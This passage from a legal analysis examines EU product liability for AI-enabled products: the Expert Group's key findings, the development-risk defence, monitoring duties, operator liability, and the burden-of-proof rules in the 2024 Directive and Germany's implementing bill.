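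The Expert Group gives the example of an airline that buys a plane whose autopilot contains a new AI element. In very exceptional circumstances, the software may crash the plane unless the pilot disables it. The airline has to learn about the feature and train its pilots. The manufacturer has to alert the airline to the risk, possibly offer training, and monitor the system once it is on the market.

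The monitoring duty can help victims whom key finding 14 would not. The producer of the heating controller may have no duty to supply a patch in 2034, but if it learns that attackers are causing fires, it could still warn owners to disconnect their controllers. Carelessly failing to warn them could breach the monitoring duty even if the producer no longer controlled updates.

Navas welcomed this recommendation, arguing that emerging technologies are never finished products, but also noted an obstacle. The Court of Justice had rejected such a duty when it examined whether French law gave victims more protection than the 1985 Directive allowed. The EU had nevertheless introduced monitoring duties for medicines, medical devices and food.

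The 2024 Directive does not create a general monitoring duty, but it leaves national claims based on fault intact. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has imposed a narrower duty to report problems. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and, in general, fuller information within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Reporting does not provide compensation to anyone, but the reports could become evidence of when a manufacturer knew about a danger.

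### Producers as backend operators

A producer that keeps updating a product may also count as its operator. Under key finding 10, the operator of a risky technology would be strictly liable for running it. Key finding 11 distinguishes between a frontend operator, who mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, and a backend operator, who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. If a technology has both, the one with more control over the risks should be liable.

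The expert group used a privately owned autonomous car to illustrate the difference between frontend and backend operators. The owner is the frontend operator because they decide when and where to drive. The backend operator is the company, either the producer or another firm, that provides cloud navigation, updates the maps and software, and decides when the car needs maintenance. The group suggested that for highly automated vehicles, legislators could place liability on the provider that runs the system and registers the car.

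Operator liability would not require a defect. If the car injured a pedestrian even though its software was as safe as people could expect, a producer with enough control could still have to pay as backend operator. This makes little difference for the heating controller, because the experts thought that smart home appliances would typically not be suitable for strict operator liability, which they reserved mainly for vehicles, drones and other machines that move in public spaces.

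Navas objects that the combined scheme is needlessly complicated. A producer could be strictly liable as backend operator and also liable for breaching a duty of care, while the user could be liable for choosing the wrong system or operating it badly. The producer and user may also have a contract. The victim then faces several possible defendants under different rules. Navas would instead distinguish between three types of defect. Producers would be strictly liable for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from others in the same series. For faulty designs and inadequate information, they would be liable only if at fault, but they would have to show that no reasonable safer design existed or that their information was complete and readable.

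The experts discussed at length whether to hold only one party strictly liable. They noted in favour of choosing the producer that technical malfunctions will probably cause most accidents with autonomous cars, and that the producer can prevent these most cheaply. But the owner decides how much to use the car, benefits from using it, and would end up paying for the producer's insurance through the car's price anyway. The experts also wanted people exposed to similar dangers to have similar protection, whether or not a defect caused the harm. Under their scheme, a person harmed by an autonomous car could claim from the operator, who could then try to recover the money from the producer if the car was defective.

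Navas is right that overlapping claims are a burden, particularly when several companies share control of a system. But the proposed alternative also mixes strict and fault-based liability, and it suits software poorly. The same faulty update usually reaches every device, so comparing one device with another would not show the defect. Courts would probably treat the error as a design defect, and the victim would lose the strict liability claim that key finding 14 was meant to provide.

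The 2024 Directive avoids most of the overlap because it does not include the operator liability that the expert group recommended. Its term "economic operator" means manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, not the people who run a technology. National rules that hold the keeper of a car strictly liable still apply.

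## The development-risk defence and the burden of proving a defect

The development-risk defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went into circulation. Suppose a kettle maker uses a new plastic, and scientists learn five years later that it gives off a poisonous vapour after repeated heating. The kettle was dangerous from the start, but under Article 7(e) of the 1985 Directive the maker is not liable if it proves that nobody could have known of the danger when the kettle went into circulation.

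The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted to abolish the development-risk defence for emerging digital technologies. The 2024 Directive keeps the defence but extends the period over which courts judge what people could have known.

### Whose knowledge counts

The leading case on the defence is Commission v United Kingdom (C-300/95), which the Court of Justice decided in 1997. The Commission had complained that the British version of the defence was too generous to producers. The Court dismissed the complaint but read Article 7(e) strictly. The producer must prove that the objective state of knowledge, including its most advanced level, could not have revealed the defect when the product went into circulation. The producer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so a kettle maker cannot argue that its engineers had never read the relevant research.

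The knowledge must also have been accessible. Izquierdo Grau (2024), in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, points out that machine translation and AI have made research easier to find, so producers find it harder to plead ignorance.

The development-risk defence was a compromise. Thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957, caused malformations in about 4,000 babies there and started a long argument about who should bear unknown risks. A draft directive of 1976 made producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, and in 1979 the European Parliament proposed exempting producers from liability for such defects. Member states could not agree, so the 1985 Directive included the defence but allowed each state to exclude it.

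Finland and Luxembourg excluded the development-risk defence for all products. Spain excluded it for medicines and food, and France for blood products. Germany kept the defence in its product liability act, except for approved products containing genetically modified organisms, and has a separate liability law for medicines.

### Two versions of the recommendation

In key finding 14, the expert group states that a "development risk defence should not apply." Later in the report, however, it explains that it would remove the defence only where it was "predictable that unforeseen developments might occur".

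Under the first version, if a heating controller learns in use to run the boiler at unsafe temperatures, the producer is liable even if no expert could have foreseen it. Under the narrower version, a court would first ask whether anyone could have predicted that the controller would behave in some unexpected way. This was predictable, because the producer created only a general framework and left the details to what the device learned in the home, so the defence fails here too.

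The narrower version still allows the defence when the defect has nothing to do with learning. If the controller's casing contains the poisonous plastic, the device's ability to learn did not make that danger any more predictable, so the producer could use the defence. Under the blunt version, the result would depend on whether a fault in the casing counts as a defect in an emerging digital technology.

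The producer of a fixed program on an unconnected device might also keep the defence under the narrower version, although testing can reveal most programming errors. Producers of connected devices could rely on it less, because the experts also attributed products' unpredictability to cyber threats and links between devices.

Taken literally, the narrower wording would cover every new medicine, since anyone can predict that something unforeseen might happen. The experts presumably meant products whose design gives a specific reason to expect surprises. If so, the two versions differ little for AI that learns in use.

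### Arguments over removing the defence

The experts argue that fairness requires removing the defence. A producer that sells a learning product chooses a design whose behaviour it cannot fully predict, and it profits from the sales. If the defence succeeds, a victim who may have had no part in that choice bears the loss. Izquierdo Grau agrees, and argues that unpredictability is a known risk of every AI product, so producers cannot treat it as unknown.

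A producer could reply that Article 7(e) concerns the particular defect, and that knowing a system may behave unexpectedly is different from being able to find a specific fault. The defence therefore depends largely on how a court describes the defect. If the defect is the exact pattern that the heating controller learned, perhaps nobody could have discovered it before the sale. But if it is the lack of a fixed temperature limit to stop the controller from learning something dangerous, a competent engineer could have noticed it. The second description fits product safety better, because engineers can build in a limit without predicting everything the controller might learn.

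Some of Izquierdo Grau's other arguments are weaker. The article treats a self-driving car's decisions as fairly predictable because they draw on data from the whole fleet, but engineers may not be able to predict from that data what the car will do in a new situation. The cybersecurity argument is more persuasive. Manufacturers can consult a European database of vulnerabilities and send out patches, so few will be able to prove that a weakness could not have been discovered at any time while they controlled the product.

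Izquierdo Grau concludes that the defence will remain limited to medicines and food. The article quotes Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, who write about automated vehicles and expected the defence to play a key role for learning algorithms.

The main argument for keeping the defence is that companies may hesitate to develop new products if they have to pay for harm from dangers that nobody could have found. Insurers also struggle to price such dangers because they have no past losses to work from.

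The effect on safety research is harder to judge. Testing before sale cannot reveal an undiscoverable defect, so liability for such defects would not improve those tests. But it might encourage producers to fund new research or release risky designs more slowly. The defence may even discourage research, because a producer that discovers a new danger can no longer claim it was undiscoverable.

The expert group accepted, in its general discussion of strict liability, that liability can deter research. But it thought the deterrent was even stronger while the law remained unsettled, because a specific rule limits the risks and helps to make them insurable. This supports a clear rule, which could include a clearly worded defence. The existing defence is not clear for AI if the result depends on how a court describes the defect.

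In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, a statement to the German parliament's legal affairs committee, the Berlin law professor Wagner (2026) argues that the development-risk defence has left no significant gaps in protection. He knows of no producer that has used it successfully in Germany in 40 years. One reason is that Germany's Federal Court of Justice does not allow the defence for manufacturing defects in individual items. Another is that a product is not defective merely because it lacks safety technology that nobody had invented when it was sold.

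This record also suggests that abolishing the defence would have cost German producers little. But the record is a poor guide to AI, because courts would probably treat most programming errors as design defects, for which the defence remains available. The expert group expected the defence to become much more important for sophisticated AI products.

According to Izquierdo Grau, most respondents to the Commission's consultation before its 2022 proposal, including most consumer organisations, opposed removing the defence. This is surprising, since removal would have helped consumers.

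### How the 2024 Directive changes the defence

Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's 2024 Directive keeps the objective test but changes the relevant time. The manufacturer must prove that knowledge could not have revealed the defect when the product reached the market or while it controlled the product. A manufacturer generally has control for as long as it can supply updates.

The "or" allows at least three readings. Suppose a manufacturer sells a heating controller in January 2028 and can update it until January 2033. In June 2030, researchers discover that a material in its temperature sensor decays, which makes the sensor report temperatures that are too low. Nobody could have known this earlier. The table shows whether the manufacturer would be liable for a fire before or after the discovery.

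| When the defect must have been undiscoverable | Fire in 2029 | Fire in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Either at the sale or during the period of control, whichever suits the manufacturer | Not liable | Not liable |
| Throughout the period of control | Liable | Liable |
| On the date of the damage, or when control ended if that was earlier | Not liable | Liable |

The wording allows the first reading, but that reading makes the change pointless because the manufacturer could always rely on the date of sale. The second reading makes the manufacturer liable for the 2029 fire because of a discovery made a year later, which defeats the purpose of the defence. The third reading avoids both problems.

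The German government's bill, submitted to the Bundestag in February 2026, adopts the third interpretation. The bill's explanatory notes add that manufacturers will have to keep up with science while they control a product, and fix defects that become discoverable. Nobody can sue to enforce this duty, but a manufacturer that neglects it may lose the defence. In the example, an update could not repair the sensor, but it could warn the owner or shut down the boiler.

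Article 11(2) lifts only the defence that a defect arose after the sale, so the development-risk defence remains. If a faulty update causes a fire, the manufacturer cannot argue that the controller was safe when it was sold, but it can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault in the update. Izquierdo Grau, writing about the 2022 proposal, concluded that manufacturers could not use the development-risk defence at all while they controlled the product. The final text does not support this, because Article 11(1)(e) expressly allows a defence based on the state of knowledge during that period.

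Recital 32, the passage in the Directive's preamble on manufacturers' liability for unexpected behaviour, comes closer to the expert group's narrower version. But a recital only helps courts interpret the articles and cannot override them. The notes to the German bill treat Recital 32 as relevant to whether a product is defective, which is a separate question from whether a defence applies.

Recital 32 could still make the defence harder to use, because it encourages courts to locate the defect in a design that allows dangerous behaviour to develop. A manufacturer will rarely be able to prove that nobody could have discovered such a flaw. The defence might succeed if nobody at the time knew that this kind of design could become dangerous.

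### National exceptions

The Commission's 2022 proposal would have ended member states' power to exclude the development-risk defence. The Council sought to restore that power in 2023, and Article 18 of the 2024 Directive restores it with limits. States may keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, so Finland and Luxembourg can keep theirs, which cover all products.

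New exclusions must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate. A state that wants one must send its draft and a justification to the Commission, then wait six months unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner.

Germany's bill largely preserves the existing position, keeping the defence in general, the exception for genetically modified products and the separate law for medicines. In the notes to the bill, the government justifies the exception on the grounds that genetic engineering could cause harm that nobody could foresee during development, and that victims should still be able to claim. The expert group used similar reasoning about digital technologies, but the bill contains no exception for AI.

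Wagner supports this choice, arguing that any liability for undiscoverable defects should cover every manufacturer and product, and that Article 18 does not allow a new exclusion that broad. This is a reasonable objection to singling out AI, which is hard to define. But Wagner also supports keeping the exception for genetically modified products, which singles out one technology because its risks are hard to foresee. Izquierdo Grau considered the power to create exceptions essential for AI, but warned that victims could have different rights in different countries.

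In its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, the German insurers' association (GDV) welcomed the decision not to go beyond EU law. The German industry federation (BDI) also welcomed it in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), but criticised the extension of product liability to software.

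### Who has to prove a defect

The development-risk defence matters only once a court has found a defect, which the victim normally has to prove. Under key finding 15, once the victim has shown that the technology caused the harm, this burden would shift to the producer if it is disproportionately difficult or costly to establish how safe the product should have been or that it fell short. The experts argued for this shift because the producer may find the relevant facts much more easily.

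Suppose a controller overheats a boiler and causes €20,000 of damage, and a specialist would charge €15,000 to analyse the software. If the owner can show that the controller's commands caused the overheating, a court could reverse the burden of proving a defect. The producer might then use its test results and the device's records to show that the controller was as safe as people could expect.

In key findings 20 and 22, the expert group proposed requiring producers to equip some products to record data about their operation. If the records were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, the court would presume that the records would have supported the victim's case, unless the other side proved otherwise. Under key finding 24, the burden of proof could also shift if someone broke a safety rule and the harm was the kind the rule was meant to prevent.

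These proposals, together with the removal of the development-risk defence, would have put considerable pressure on producers of opaque systems. A producer that cannot explain why its system acted as it did may be unable to prove that the system was safe. Its liability would then depend on little more than whether the system caused the harm.

Article 10 of the 2024 Directive is more cautious. It leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, but a court must presume a defect in four situations:

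- The claimant has presented a plausible case, and the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk in question.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.
- Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

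The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Under key finding 15, the producer could also avoid liability by proving that there was no defect, so the main difference is what the victim has to show first. The fourth presumption requires the victim to show that a defect is likely, but key finding 15 does not. Article 10 is more favourable to claimants in one respect, because in cases of excessive difficulty the court can also presume that the defect caused the damage if the claimant shows that this is likely. The expert group dealt with causation separately and would have made it easier to prove only after weighing several factors.

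The difference may not matter for the boiler, because overheating in normal use could well be an obvious malfunction, and the court would then presume a defect. It matters more if a medical app fails to detect a cancer. Even a good app will miss some cancers, so one miss is not necessarily a malfunction and does not make a defect likely. Under key finding 15, a patient who proved that the app's error caused harm could have asked the court to make the developer prove that the app was safe enough. Under Article 10, the patient will probably need more evidence, such as a high error rate in the developer's own tests.

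Article 9 can help the patient obtain those test results, but it covers only evidence the defendant has. If a device never recorded what it was doing, there may be nothing to disclose and therefore no presumption. Key finding 22 would have helped the victim in that situation.

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, but under Article 10 a breach of safety requirements only creates a presumption that the manufacturer can rebut. Wagner notes that these rules contradict each other and leaves it to the Court of Justice to resolve the conflict.

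In DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chambers of industry and commerce argue that the new evidence rules conflict with basic principles of German civil procedure. They say companies will have to compile extensive documentation to guard against claimants who are fishing for information, and they want better protection for trade secrets. Wagner thinks it is too late to reopen the Directive's main choices, but also calls for confidential evidence to be examined in closed proceedings.

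A manufacturer that cannot rebut a presumption of defect may still use the development-risk defence. This will be difficult if nobody has identified the defect, because the manufacturer has to prove that existing knowledge could not have revealed it. If a system is too complex for the victim to analyse, the manufacturer may therefore be unable to prove the defence.
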